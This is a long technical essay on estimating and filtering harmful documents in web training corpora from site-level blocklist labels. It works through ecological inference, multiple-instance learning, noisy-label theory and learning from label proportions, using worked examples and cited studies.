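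Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, allow both rates to rise or fall steadily with the group's share, which is roughly what happens in the three-part corpus. The equation for the total then has a constant, an X_j term and an X_j² term. The data can determine these three coefficients, but there are four unknowns: a starting level and a rate of change for each group. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate a range instead of a single estimate. They tested the approach on 459 datasets with known answers, from fields such as public health and political science. Where the data met their conditions, the range was on average about 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the truth more than 97% of the time. The published version extends the collection to 8,430 datasets.

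This is a real improvement, and King, who had once offered a single estimate, is a co-author. But even if the running example met the conditions and its ranges shrank by 45%, they would still be about 16 points wide for precision and about 55 points wide for recall.

### Comparing similar parts

Another remedy is to compare only parts that are alike in other respects. Suppose a corpus has two parts about hobbies and two about politics, and that 12% of the flagged documents in each part are harmful.

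| Topic | Flagged share | Harm rate, unflagged documents | Total harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.160% |
| Hobbies | 0.8% | 0.10% | 0.195% |
| Politics | 1.5% | 0.30% | 0.476% |
| Politics | 2% | 0.30% | 0.534% |

A regression on all four parts gives a harm rate of about 28% for flagged documents, but the correct rate is 12%. The estimate is too high because politics has more flagged documents and also more harm among its unflagged ones. Separate regressions for the two topics, using unrounded totals, both give 12%.

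Real corpora differ in many ways besides topic, and running a separate regression for every combination of language, topic and date would soon leave too little data for each one. In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), who also ran the North Carolina test, developed a method for using many features at once. The method is semiparametric, so the auditor doesn't have to specify in advance how the features affect the harm rates.

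The method models each part's total harm rate as a straight-line function of its flagged share, with a slope and intercept that can vary with the part's features. It then predicts the harm rate each part would have if all its documents were flagged, and averages these predictions, giving more weight to parts with more flagged documents. Next, it corrects the average using the differences between the actual and fitted total harm rates, weighted by a second fitted model. In large samples, the final estimate is right if at least one of the two models is correct.

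The method requires an assumption that McCartan and Kuriwaki call "coarsening at random". Among parts with the same features, the average harm rates of flagged and unflagged documents must not depend on the flagged share or the number of documents in the part. This is much weaker than Goodman's assumption. McCartan and Kuriwaki point out that an analyst studying voting without any features would have to assume that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural county.

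The flagged share must also vary among parts with the same features. If both politics parts had a flagged share of 2%, there would be no slope to measure between them. Adding features makes the assumption more believable but leaves less variation to learn from. In the Wallace example, the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would be a sensible feature to include, but it predicts the Black share of the population so well that the estimate would become very unstable.

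In the North Carolina test, this method used precincts' education, age, income, population density and distance from a city or university. Its estimates were close to the true values for white and Hispanic voters. For Black voters, its estimate was closer than those of the other methods, but it still overestimated their Democratic share, and the true value was outside its margin of error.

No one can fully check the assumption from totals. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a statistical test but warn that it has limited power, and they recommend a sensitivity analysis instead. The analysis calculates how far an unmeasured feature could shift the estimate, given how strongly that feature is related to the flagged share and to the total harm rate. To judge how strong those relationships could realistically be, the auditor can compare the unmeasured feature with the features already in the model.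 In North Carolina, leaving out any one of the measured features would have shifted the estimated gap between Black and white voters by less than 10 points. An unmeasured feature would therefore have to be far more important than any of these to make the gap disappear.

### Which assumptions suit web data

These tests all used data about people, such as votes and health records, so they don't show how accurate the methods are for web documents. Research on blocklists and forums gives some idea of which assumptions are reasonable.

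The bounds are valid if both totals cover the same documents and the harm total is correct. The harm total usually comes from a classifier, which can make errors, so the auditor should calculate the bounds for the lowest and highest plausible harm totals.

When the label and the audit concern the same kind of harm, such as pornography, we can usually assume that flagged documents are harmful more often than unflagged ones. This assumption can fail when the kinds of harm differ. For example, a list that flagged Voat's QAnon forum for misinformation would do worse than chance in an audit of toxicity, because the general forums were more toxic.

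The harm rate among flagged documents probably varies between parts of a corpus with different topics or crawl dates. Hateful sentences were more common in some parts of Stormfront than in others, and some sites at the "adult" addresses in OSCAR had apparently changed owners.

The least credible assumption is that unflagged documents have the same harm rate in every part of the corpus. This rate depends on how thoroughly list-makers have covered a language or topic, and on how much harmful text people post on ordinary sites there. Either could easily be related to the flagged share. Adjusting for language, topic and crawl date would help, but the auditor should still ask why two otherwise similar parts have different flagged shares. If one has a larger share because it contains more extremist communities, the harm rates of their unflagged documents probably differ too.

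The best case would be two crawls whose share of forum documents differs for a reason unrelated to harm. Suppose the forums' servers were down during one crawl, and a second crawl soon afterwards saved the forums as well as the same pages from every other site. In the running example, the harm rate would be 0.165% without the forums and 0.284% with them. The first figure is the harm rate of unflagged documents, and the equation gives 12% for the forums. But an error of only 0.01 percentage points in the second figure would change the forum estimate by a full percentage point, and two real crawls would differ in many other ways.

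An auditor who has the documents can read a sample of them instead of looking for such accidents. King writes that even a small survey can greatly improve the estimates, and reading documents is easier than asking people how they voted decades ago. Ecological inference is more useful when a developer publishes totals but keeps the documents private or has deleted them. The auditor can then report the bounds with confidence, but should state the assumption behind any single estimate and explain why it should hold for that corpus.

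## Learning about documents from labelled collections: multiple-instance learning

Ecological inference uses only counts, so it can't distinguish one document in a flagged source from another. A developer who has the text can compare documents across sources. A kind of post that appears on flagged forums but never on ordinary sites is more likely to be harmful than a kind that appears on both. *Multiple-instance learning* is the branch of machine learning that trains on labelled collections, called *bags*, of unlabelled items, called *instances*. Here each source is a bag and each document in it is an instance.

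### From key chains to websites

*Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Each member of an office's staff has a key chain with one key that opens the supply room. They hand over their key chains without saying which key it is, and the locksmith has to work out what shape of key opens the door without trying any of them in it.

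The real application was drug design. Some of a molecule's bonds can rotate, so it can take many shapes, and a drug works if one of those shapes fits a pocket in a much larger molecule. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds but not which shape bound. The molecule is the bag, its shapes are the instances, and the aim is to learn which shapes fit.

The *standard assumption* is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, point out that this rule is asymmetric. A negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, but a positive label doesn't identify which instances are positive. For websites, a site would be positive if it had at least one harmful page. Every page from a negative site would then be a reliable example of harmless text, while a positive site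 would supply a mixture of harmful and harmless pages that aren't labelled individually.

Dietterich and colleagues tested several algorithms for predicting which molecules smell of musk. The simplest treated every shape a musky molecule can take as a positive example, just as a developer might give every post its forum's label. Another algorithm did much better. It started from a single shape and looked for the smallest range of shapes that included at least one from every musky molecule and none from the non-musky molecules.

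### Which rule a source label follows

The standard assumption suits musk molecules, but Foulds and Frank show that it doesn't suit every problem. It works for recognising a waterfall in a photograph, because one part showing a waterfall is enough. It fails for a beach, which needs both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the open sea.

The standard assumption fits a source label that means at least one document is harmful. If the label means that a large share is harmful, a site should count as positive only when its harm rate is above some cut-off. In the running example, a cut-off of 10% would flag only the forums. The cut-off has to be a share rather than a number of pages, because a large site can reach a fixed number even with a low harm rate. A site with 100,000 pages and a harm rate of 0.02% has about 20 harmful pages. *Learning from Majority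 Label* (2025) studies a related rule, in which a bag gets the label of its most common kind of instance. Its method learned to classify instances more easily when the majority was larger. The majority rule might work for dedicated pornography sites, but it would give the label "harmless" to a forum where 12% of documents are harmful.

Reputation is harder to express as a rule. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, analyse a family of rules that runs from the average of the instances' scores to their maximum. For scores between 0 and 1, these rules raise each score to a power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. If harmful documents score 1 and harmless ones 0, *p* = 1 gives the harm rate, which is 0.12 for the forums, 0.005 for the platforms and 0.0002 for the other sites. With *p* = 10, the values are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.43, because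 the worst documents count for much more. If a publisher's reputation rests on a few notorious articles, people have presumably judged it by something like a high *p*.

But Sabato and Tishby assume that the learner knows in advance the rule that determines a source's label from the labels of its documents, and nobody knows such a rule for reputations. A site's reputation may even come from its owner or history and have little to do with its current pages. In that case, multiple-instance learning offers no way to infer the documents' labels from the site's. The average is more useful as a rule when a developer knows what share of each source's documents is harmful, because the developer can then train on those shares.

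### Why large sites are nearly always positive

If each of a site's *n* pages is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this to the three harm rates in the running example.

| Pages on the site | Other sites (0.02%) | Platforms (0.5%) | Forums (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 5% | 72% |
| 100 | 2% | 39% | over 99.9% |
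| 1,000 | 18% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under the standard assumption, a site's label depends heavily on its size. An ordinary site with 10,000 pages is more likely to be positive than a forum with ten pages, even though the forum's harm rate is 600 times as high.

This makes the rule a poor basis for a blocklist. Suppose the other sites in the running example, which hold 6.9 million documents, had 100 pages each. About 2% of them would be positive, and blocking those would remove about 137,000 documents. If the sites had 10,000 pages each, blocking the positive ones would remove about 6 million. Both blocklists would remove the same 1,380 harmful documents.

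It also deprives the learner of its most useful examples, because only negative bags have instances whose labels are certain. Small sites can still be negative, and there are millions of them. But personal blogs and shop pages may not look much like posts on a large platform, so the learner would have few examples of platform text known to be harmless.

In practice, harmful pages cluster, so more large sites are completely clean than the table suggests. But confirming that a site is clean would require reading every page, and nobody does that. An unflagged site is only one that no list-maker has objected to. In the running example, the unflagged sources contain 16,380 harmful documents, which the standard assumption would treat as certainly harmless.

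Positive labels can be wrong too, if a crawler saves only part of a site. If it saves ten random pages from a forum where 12% of pages are harmful, there is a 28% chance that none of the ten is harmful. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) allows for this by treating a bag as a distribution from which the learner sees a sample. That fits the web well, since sites keep adding pages and a crawl saves only some of them.

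### What theory promises if pages are independent

Learning theorists usually ask whether a kind of rule is *PAC-learnable*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A kind of rule is PAC-learnable if an algorithm given enough random examples will, with high probability, find a rule with a low error rate. The algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

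Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), proved the best-known positive result. They assume that all instances in all bags are independent draws from the same distribution. For websites with *r* pages each, the argument goes like this:

1. Take one random page from each site and give it the site's label.
2. If the page is harmful, the label is always "positive", which is correct.
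3. If the page is harmless, the label is correct only if the site's other *r* − 1 pages are harmless too. With a share *q* of harmless pages overall, this has probability *q*^(*r* − 1).
4. Since the other pages are independent of this one, that probability is the same for every harmless page. The errors are therefore random and affect only harmless pages.

Theorists call this *one-sided random noise*. An algorithm that can efficiently learn a kind of rule despite such noise can also learn it efficiently from bags.

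The noise can still be severe. If every site had a harm rate of 0.02%, 98% of harmless pages would get the right label on sites of 100 pages, but only 14% would on sites of 10,000. On sites of 100,000 pages, about two harmless pages in a billion would. By Doran and Ray's calculation, the number of examples that guarantees an accurate page classifier grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the share of harmless pages labelled correctly, so a tenfold increase in site size can make a practical method unworkable.

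### Why pages from one site are not independent

Pages on the same site share authors, topics, moderators and a page template. Harmful pages also tend to appear together, as in Stormfront's political sub-forums.

Blocklists would have no purpose under Blum and Kalai's assumption, which makes learning easy. If all pages on the web came from the same distribution, every site would have the same harm rate apart from chance, so blocking a notorious forum would be no better than removing the same number of pages at random.

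Learning can be very hard when the instances in a bag are not independent. *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, 2000) studied rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each of an instance's features, the kind Dietterich and colleagues used for molecules. According to Sabato and Tishby's description of the hardness result, an algorithm that could learn these rules efficiently from any distribution of bags could also efficiently learn formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". That would give fast randomised algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The result applies to algorithms that must output a rule of this kind, so other cases may be easier.

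Doran and Ray explain where the difficulty comes from. In the proof, each bag represents one case, meaning a choice of true or false for A, B, C and D. The bag has one instance for each bracket in the formula, and that instance is positive if the case satisfies the bracket. Each instance also records the whole case. If a case satisfies the first bracket but not the second, the second instance is negative. However, it only appears alongside the first instance, which is positive, so it never appears in a negative bag.

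Their more familiar example is a set of photographs labelled by whether they show a spoon. If there is a fork beside every spoon, and no forks in the other photographs, you can't tell from the labels which object is the spoon. A single photograph with a fork and no spoon would be enough to tell.

They therefore replace independence with two weaker conditions. Positive instances never appear in negative bags, and every kind of negative instance appears in a negative bag with probability at least γ (gamma), where γ is greater than zero. Under these conditions, a learner can find an accurate rule for classifying instances from a feasible number of examples, though the computation may be slow for some kinds of rule.

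Whether websites meet the second condition depends on the classifier's input. Parenting sites have posts much like those in Stormfront's homeschooling sub-forum, so if the input is only the words of the post, the classifier can learn from the parenting sites that such posts are harmless. If the input also includes the forum's name, menu and signatures, the classifier can't learn this, because no ordinary site has pages like that. Each page then carries information that identifies its bag, as in the hardness proof. Slang and usernames may identify the forum even after a developer has removed the menus.

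The first condition fails whenever there are harmful comments on unflagged sites. Removing templates from the text doesn't fix that.

### How many labelled sites a learner needs

Sabato and Tishby drop the independence assumption and ask how many labelled bags a learner needs to predict the labels of new bags. Their answer uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of items that a family of rules can label in every possible way. More flexible families have a higher VC dimension, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

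If a family of rules for pages has VC dimension *d*, and no site has more than *r* pages, the VC dimension for sites is at most the larger of 16 and

2*d* × log₂(2*er*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The proof starts from the observation that two page rules can disagree about a site only if they disagree about at least one of its pages. There are therefore no more ways to label a set of sites than to label all their pages.

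Going from 100 to 10,000 pages per site raises this limit from about 18*d* to about 31*d*, and the number of labelled sites that the learner needs less than doubles. Sabato and Tishby also prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label new sites automatically, but it doesn't help much with filtering documents, since Sabato and Tishby say they don't try to classify instances. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) gives efficient algorithms for some families of rules even when the instances in a bag depend on one another, but it also aims to label future bags rather than individual instances.

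### Right about every site and wrong about the pages

A classifier can label every site correctly and still fail to identify harmful pages. For example, 100 flagged forums and 100 ordinary sites might have 100 pages each. Every forum has 12 harmful posts and one harmless page of house rules, with wording that no ordinary site uses. The ordinary sites have no harmful posts. A classifier could recognise every forum by its house rules alone and miss all the harmful posts.

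Classifier A flags the harmful posts, and classifier B flags only the house rules. If a site counts as positive when it has at least one flagged page, both classifiers get all 200 sites right. Classifier A also classifies all 20,000 pages correctly. Classifier B removes 100 harmless pages and misses all 1,200 harmful ones, so its precision and recall are both zero.

The site labels give no reason to prefer A to B. Training may well produce B, because one standard page is easier to recognise than many different hateful posts. B also satisfies the standard assumption, so a method designed to respect that assumption could still learn B. An ordinary site with the same house rules would rule out B, because B would wrongly label that site as hateful.

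A classifier can also be very accurate on pages but inaccurate on sites. One that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless pages would wrongly flag at least one page on 63% of clean sites with 1,000 pages each. Doran and Ray prove that the error rate for bags is at most the error rate for instances multiplied by the largest bag size. This bound guarantees very little for large sites. A developer should therefore test a page filter on pages, whatever its score on sites.

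### Tests of neural networks

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular neural networks respect the standard assumption. They made artificial bags of random points. Positive bags included a few positive points that were slightly hard to recognise. In training, every negative bag also had one very distinctive harmless point as a marker. In the test, the marker appeared in the positive bags instead.

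A model that follows the standard assumption should ignore the marker, since a harmless instance can't make a bag negative. But a model can get a perfect training score by classifying every bag as positive unless it has the marker. Four of the models did this. Their AUC was 1.0 in training and 0.0 in the test, so in the test they ranked every negative bag above every positive one.

Raff and Holt report that a fifth model, based on a Hopfield network, also failed. But its training AUC was only 0.495, so it never learned the task, and its test result is little evidence of which rule it would have followed. Two other neural networks passed with a test AUC of 1.0. One of them, mi-Net, is an older design that scores each instance separately and uses the highest of those scores as the bag's score.

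Something similar could happen with websites. If the ordinary sites in the training data had privacy policies and the flagged forums didn't, a model could learn to treat a missing policy as a sign of harm. A forum could then avoid detection by adding a privacy policy. Raff and Holt mention real attacks of this type, in which people got malicious software past antivirus programs by adding harmless content.

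Another of their tests is relevant to site size. A bag was positive only if it had two particular kinds of point. Negative bags had just one of the two kinds, with one or two copies in training and 35 to 40 in the test. This would mislead a model that relied on the number of copies, much as a large site that repeats the same kind of page many times might mislead a classifier trained on small sites. Here mi-Net did no better than guessing, while two of the models that had failed the marker test got a perfect AUC. No model did well on all the tests, and Raff and Holt warn that passing a test doesn't prove that a model is sound.

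*Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (Jang and Kwon, 2024) measured performance on bags and instances separately, using artificial bags made from images of handwritten digits.

| Method | AUC for bags | AUC for instances |
|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Loss-Attention | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| SA-AbMILP | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Attention MIL | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Conjunctive MIL | 0.95 | 0.95 |
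| Additive MIL | 0.92 | 0.81 |

TransMIL scored best on bags, by a small margin, and worst on instances, where it was barely better than guessing. Anyone who chose a method by its accuracy on bags would have picked the least suitable one for filtering documents.

Jang and Kwon attribute this to most of these methods mixing information from the whole bag into each instance's score. Conjunctive MIL scores each instance from its own features, then sets how much that score counts towards the bag's label. In a separate experiment on artificial records of web traffic, they gave this method information about each instance's position in the sequence. It ranked the instances better when this information affected only the weights, and worse when it affected the scores. This suggests that a web filter could use a site's address to help set how much a page counts towards the site's label, but should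 not use it to score the page.

They also claim to prove that conjunctive methods can learn about instances even when the instances in a bag depend on one another. This can't be true for every set of bags. Classifier B scores each page from its own content, yet no method could learn from those site labels that B is wrong. Jang and Kwon's definitions give each instance in the training data its bag's label, which may be why they missed the problem. Separate scoring is safer to treat as a necessary condition, as *LadderMIL* (2025) does when restating one of their results.

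More recent methods still learn mainly from bag labels. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes a model that reads a set of labelled bags and predicts the label of a new one, and is trained only to make that prediction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the standard assumption to judge the steps of a solution from its final outcome. It scores the instances, pools the scores into a prediction for the bag and trains on the bag's label. With websites, this kind of training could produce either classifier A or classifier B. In *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) also report that neural networks for this task can get worse while learning to represent the instances.

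### Ranking pages by inherited labels

Giving every page its site's label ignores the multiple-instance problem, but it can still work well for ranking. Doran and Ray train an ordinary classifier to estimate the chance that an instance comes from a positive bag. Under their two conditions, this chance is 1 for a positive instance and at most 1 − γ for a negative one, so sorting instances by this chance puts the positive ones first. Their experiments on 55 data sets supported this approach.

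Choosing a cut-off is harder, because many harmless instances also have a high chance of coming from a positive bag. In Raff and Holt's marker test, a method that uses inherited labels had an AUC of 0.998 but an accuracy of only 77%. This may partly explain why the same shortcut did so badly on musk molecules, where Dietterich and colleagues counted correct predictions instead of measuring the ranking.

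On the web, even the ranking can be wrong. In the running example, only 42% of the harmful documents come from flagged forums, while a harmless page of house rules may appear only on those forums. A classifier that perfectly estimated each document's chance of having a flagged source would therefore rank the house rules above a hateful comment of the kind that people also post under newspaper articles.

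## Treating source labels as noisy document labels

Training on inherited source labels can rank documents correctly if harmful documents look alike across sources, and harmless ones do too. The house rules in the last example break this condition because they are harmless documents that appear only on flagged forums. When the condition holds, the flagged and unflagged documents are mixtures of the same two kinds of document, harmful and harmless, in different proportions. In the running example, 12% of the flagged documents are harmful, compared with 0.165% of the unflagged ones.

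Another way to describe the same situation is as *class-conditional noise*, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the document is harmful. In the running example, the inherited label is wrong for 58% of harmful documents and 0.88% of harmless ones. If the noise is class-conditional, a hateful essay and a hateful joke have the same 58% chance of being labeled "harmless". The one-sided noise in Blum and Kalai's argument is a special case of class-conditional noise.

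The condition is easier to believe for particles in a detector than for forum posts, which are less uniform. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) wanted to tell neutrons from gamma rays. Pure samples of neutrons are very hard to collect, because nuclear reactions that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays. Physicists can get one sample that is nearly all gamma rays and another that may be about half neutrons. But a gamma ray presumably leaves much the same trace in both samples.

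### Why the ranking comes out right

Suppose that a certain kind of document makes up a share h of all harmful documents and a share g of all harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is then r = h ÷ g. As before, let b_f be the harm rate among flagged documents and b_u the rate among unflagged ones. This kind of document makes up b_f × h + (1 − b_f) × g of the flagged documents, and b_u × h + (1 − b_u) × g of the unflagged ones. Dividing one by the other, and cancelling g, shows how many times more common it is among flagged documents:

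R = (b_f × r + 1 − b_f) ÷ (b_u × r + 1 − b_u)

R rises with r whenever b_f is greater than b_u, because its slope has the same sign as b_f − b_u. In that case, sorting documents by R gives the same order as sorting them by r. In the running example, R is 0.88 for a kind of document that is never harmful, 1 for a kind that is equally common among harmful and harmless documents, and 72.5 for a kind that is always harmful.

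Blanchard and colleagues prove that every cut-off on r matches some cut-off on R, so both rankings offer the same trade-offs between recall and harmless documents lost. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the equivalent result for probabilities. As long as the blocklist is better than chance, a classifier that accurately estimates each document's probability of coming from a flagged source also ranks documents correctly by their probability of harm, even though nobody has read any of them.

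Learning takes more documents when the blocklist is poor. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) gives an upper limit on the ranking error that is proportional to 1 ÷ (b_f − b_u). For the forums, the limit is about 8.4 times as large as with correct labels. Limits of this type usually shrink with the square root of the number of documents, so the developer would need about 71 times as many documents for the same guarantee. With a blocklist of pornography sites that are 95% harmful, the developer would need only about 11% more documents.

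The choice of loss function, which sets the penalty for each mistake in training, can also matter. The usual logistic loss leads to the right ranking if the model is flexible and has plenty of data, because the model can then accurately estimate the chance that a document's source is flagged. A simpler model can only approximate that chance, and mislabelled documents can distort the approximation. Charoenphakdee and colleagues recommend *symmetric* losses, for which the penalties for scoring a document as harmful and as harmless always add up to the same constant. Mislabelled documents then shrink the differences in average penalty between models without changing which model is best. But a symmetric loss can't be convex unless it takes negative values, so training may settle on a poor solution.

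### Why cut-offs still need the harm rates

A developer can't determine from the right ranking alone where to stop removing documents. The table converts the probability that a document is harmful into the probability that it came from a flagged source, assuming class-conditional noise in the running example.

| Chance of harm | Chance of a flagged source |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88% |
| 0.28% (corpus average) | 1.0% |
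| 1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 21.6% |
| 100% | 42.3% |

A document that is certainly harmful has only a 42.3% chance of coming from a flagged forum, so a developer who removed documents with a score above 50% would remove nothing. A cut-off of 21.6% would remove the documents that are more likely harmful than not. A developer willing to lose 100 harmless documents for each harmful one removed needs a cut-off of about 1.3%, which is hard to set reliably because the average document scores 1.0%.

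Developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which changes the scores again. If half of the training documents came from the forums, a score of 50% would mean that R is 1, so the document would have a 0.28% chance of being harmful, the same as a document picked at random from the corpus. A document would need a score above about 96% to be more likely harmful than not.

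Menon and colleagues show that a developer who doesn't know the harm rates can still minimise the *balanced error*, the average of the share of harmful documents missed and the share of harmless documents lost, by removing every document for which R is above 1. They also prove that this is essentially the only measure of its type that can be minimised without those rates. But the corpus has 351 times as many harmless documents as harmful ones, so the balanced error counts missing one harmful document the same as losing 351 harmless ones, a weighting few developers would choose.

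The two mixtures don't determine their harm rates without a further assumption. The same documents would also be consistent with all forum text being one pure ingredient and all other text being the other, which would make b_f 100% and b_u zero. Blanchard and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that neither ingredient is partly made of the other. The harm rates then follow from the largest value of R, which is b_f ÷ b_u, and the smallest, which is (1 − b_f) ÷ (1 − b_u). Solving with 72.5 and 0.88 gives back 12% for b_f and 0.165% for b_u.

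A page of house rules that appears only on the forums would make the largest R infinite, and the method would estimate that unflagged sources contain no harm. Reading a sample of documents is a safer way to estimate the rates, as a later section explains.

### Measuring a classifier against source labels

A developer without document labels may be tempted to test a classifier on source labels as well. The AUC would then be the chance that a random flagged document scores higher than a random unflagged one. The mixture argument gives its relation to the true AUC, the chance that a harmful document scores higher than a harmless one. There are three cases:

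- The flagged document is harmful and the unflagged one isn't, with probability b_f × (1 − b_u). The flagged one scores higher with probability AUC.
- The unflagged document is harmful and the flagged one isn't, with probability (1 − b_f) × b_u. The flagged one scores higher with probability 1 − AUC.
- Both are harmful or both are harmless. Each is then equally likely to score higher.

Adding these up gives a formula that Menon and colleagues state in a slightly different form:

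AUC against source labels − ½ = (b_f − b_u) × (true AUC − ½)

In the running example, b_f − b_u is 0.118, so even a perfect harm detector scores only 0.56. The table compares this detector with other classifiers.

| Classifier | AUC against source labels | True AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect harm detector | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Good harm detector | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Perfect detector of flagged sources | 1.00 | 0.71 |
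| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who picked the classifier that scored best against source labels would pick the source detector, which is much worse at finding harm than either harm detector. The scores of the good and perfect harm detectors would differ by only about 0.01, which sampling error could easily hide.

The formula can also help reveal when a classifier has learned something other than harm. If the mixture condition holds, no classifier can score above 0.56 on this corpus except by chance, so a score of 0.9 would mean that the classifier had found some other difference between flagged and unflagged documents. (The next section describes a test with random labels that checks for this directly.) A high score is less useful as a warning for dedicated pornography sites. With a harm rate of 95% on the flagged sites, a perfect harm detector would score 0.97, so a developer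 should hope for a high score.

### Fake news from 111 labelled sources

In *Weakly Supervised Learning for Fake News Detection on Twitter*, Helmstetter and Paulheim trained classifiers almost entirely on source labels. They took 65 fake news sources from published lists, along with 46 trustworthy news sites, and collected 401,414 of their tweets, mostly from 2017. Each tweet inherited its source's label, which gave 110,787 "fake" tweets and 290,627 "real" ones.

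Helmstetter and Paulheim then inspected a sample of the "fake" tweets by hand. Only 15% were fake news, while 40% were real news. The rest either weren't news or were tweets they couldn't classify. They assumed that trustworthy sources rarely post fake news and didn't report a similar check of the "real" tweets.

They expected the training to work anyway because the same real news would appear among the "real" tweets, which were nearly three times as numerous. This is an informal version of the mixture argument. If 85% of the "fake" tweets were harmless and looked just like the "real" ones, a harmless tweet would have about a 24% chance of coming from a fake-news source, well below a 50% cut-off. With equal numbers of "fake" and "real" tweets, the chance would be 46%, and small errors could push many harmless tweets over the cut-off.

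The table gives their best results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are high.

| Information used | Finding tweets from fake-news sources | Finding fake tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tweet and account | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The first column suggests that the mixture condition didn't hold. If harmless tweets had looked alike in both groups, and fake ones had too, no classifier could have scored above 0.43 there, which is the score for calling every tweet fake. Even if all the undecided and non-news tweets had counted as fake, the limit would have been 0.75. So the classifier must have learned something else about the sources, such as their favourite topics or writing style.

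The second column shows the more important test, on 232 tweets that Helmstetter and Paulheim describe as hand-labelled. Journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged half of them fake, and all of those came from sources outside the training data. The other half were the trustworthy sources' tweets worded most like the fake ones, and Helmstetter and Paulheim removed these tweets from the training data.

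So only the fake half came from new sources. The real half came from the same trustworthy accounts that the classifier had trained on, and its labels were still source labels. A classifier could label many of these tweets correctly by recognising the style of a familiar newspaper. The problem is worse for the 0.90 result, because account information, such as the number of followers, makes a familiar newspaper easy to recognise.

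A balanced test set also raises F1. Calling all 232 tweets fake would score 0.67, so 0.77 is less impressive than it seems. If precision and recall were equal, the classifier still got about 77% of the tweets right, well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Sampling error alone would put its recall between about 69% and 85%, and reporting the best of several learning methods on so few tweets probably raised the score a little.

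The same classifier would do far worse on a corpus in which harm is rare. Suppose it catches 77% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 23% of harmless ones. In the running example, where 0.28% of documents are harmful, less than 1% of the documents it flagged would be harmful. The true figure for tweets might be better, because Helmstetter and Paulheim chose real tweets that resembled the fake ones. But 116 harmless examples are too few to establish a false alarm rate low enough for web data. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 2.5%, and at that rate it would flag roughly 250,000 harmless documents in the running example.

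The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a classifier can learn something useful about individual tweets from labels on 111 sources. It doesn't show how much of what the classifier learned was about whether the tweets were true.

### When each source's harm rate is known

A forum with a harm rate of 12% gets the same flag as one with a rate of 90%. If a developer knows each source's harm rate, they can use *learning from label proportions*, which trains a classifier for individual documents on groups of documents with known shares of positives. Much of the recent research comes from online advertising, where privacy rules may let an advertiser learn how many people in a group bought something, but not which ones.

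The simplest method would give each document its source's harm rate as a label, such as 0.12 for every forum post. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, show that this works badly when bags are random groups of documents, because each document has little influence on the share in its bag. They correct the label to:

k(a − p) + p

Here k is the number of documents in the bag, a is the share of them that are harmful, and p is the harm rate of the whole corpus. The bag has k × a harmful documents, and the other k − 1 documents would have (k − 1) × p on average. Subtracting the second number from the first gives an estimate for the remaining document, which can be rearranged into the formula.

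For example, suppose that p is 10% and a bag of ten documents has two harmful ones. Every document in it gets the label 1.1. If the bag had no harmful documents, every label would be −0.9. Labels assigned this way average exactly 1 for harmful documents and 0 for harmless ones, even though individual labels can be negative or greater than 1.

The labels become very noisy in large bags because they depend on how many of the other documents happen to be harmful. For a given document, the label's variance is (k − 1) × p × (1 − p), which grows in proportion to k. With the running example's harm rate of 0.28%, the standard deviation is about 0.5 for bags of 100 documents and 5.3 for bags of 10,000, while the difference the classifier has to learn is always 1. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove similar linear growth for the errors in training and conclude that the method needs roughly k times as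 many documents as training on individual labels.

*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) removes this growth by also subtracting the average from the model's side of the calculation, so the variance of the estimate for a bag no longer depends on the bag's size. But the paper cites a proof that, for some problems, no method's error can shrink faster than in proportion to 1 ÷ the number of bags. In those cases, the harm rate of a site with 10,000 pages is about as useful as one labelled page.

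Both methods assume that bags are random draws from the same corpus, but websites aren't. In the running example, every post on a forum with 1,000 posts and a harm rate of 12% would get a corrected label of about 117, whether or not it was hateful. Every page on a harmless site of the same size would get −2.8. A classifier trained on these labels would mainly learn to recognise the forum.

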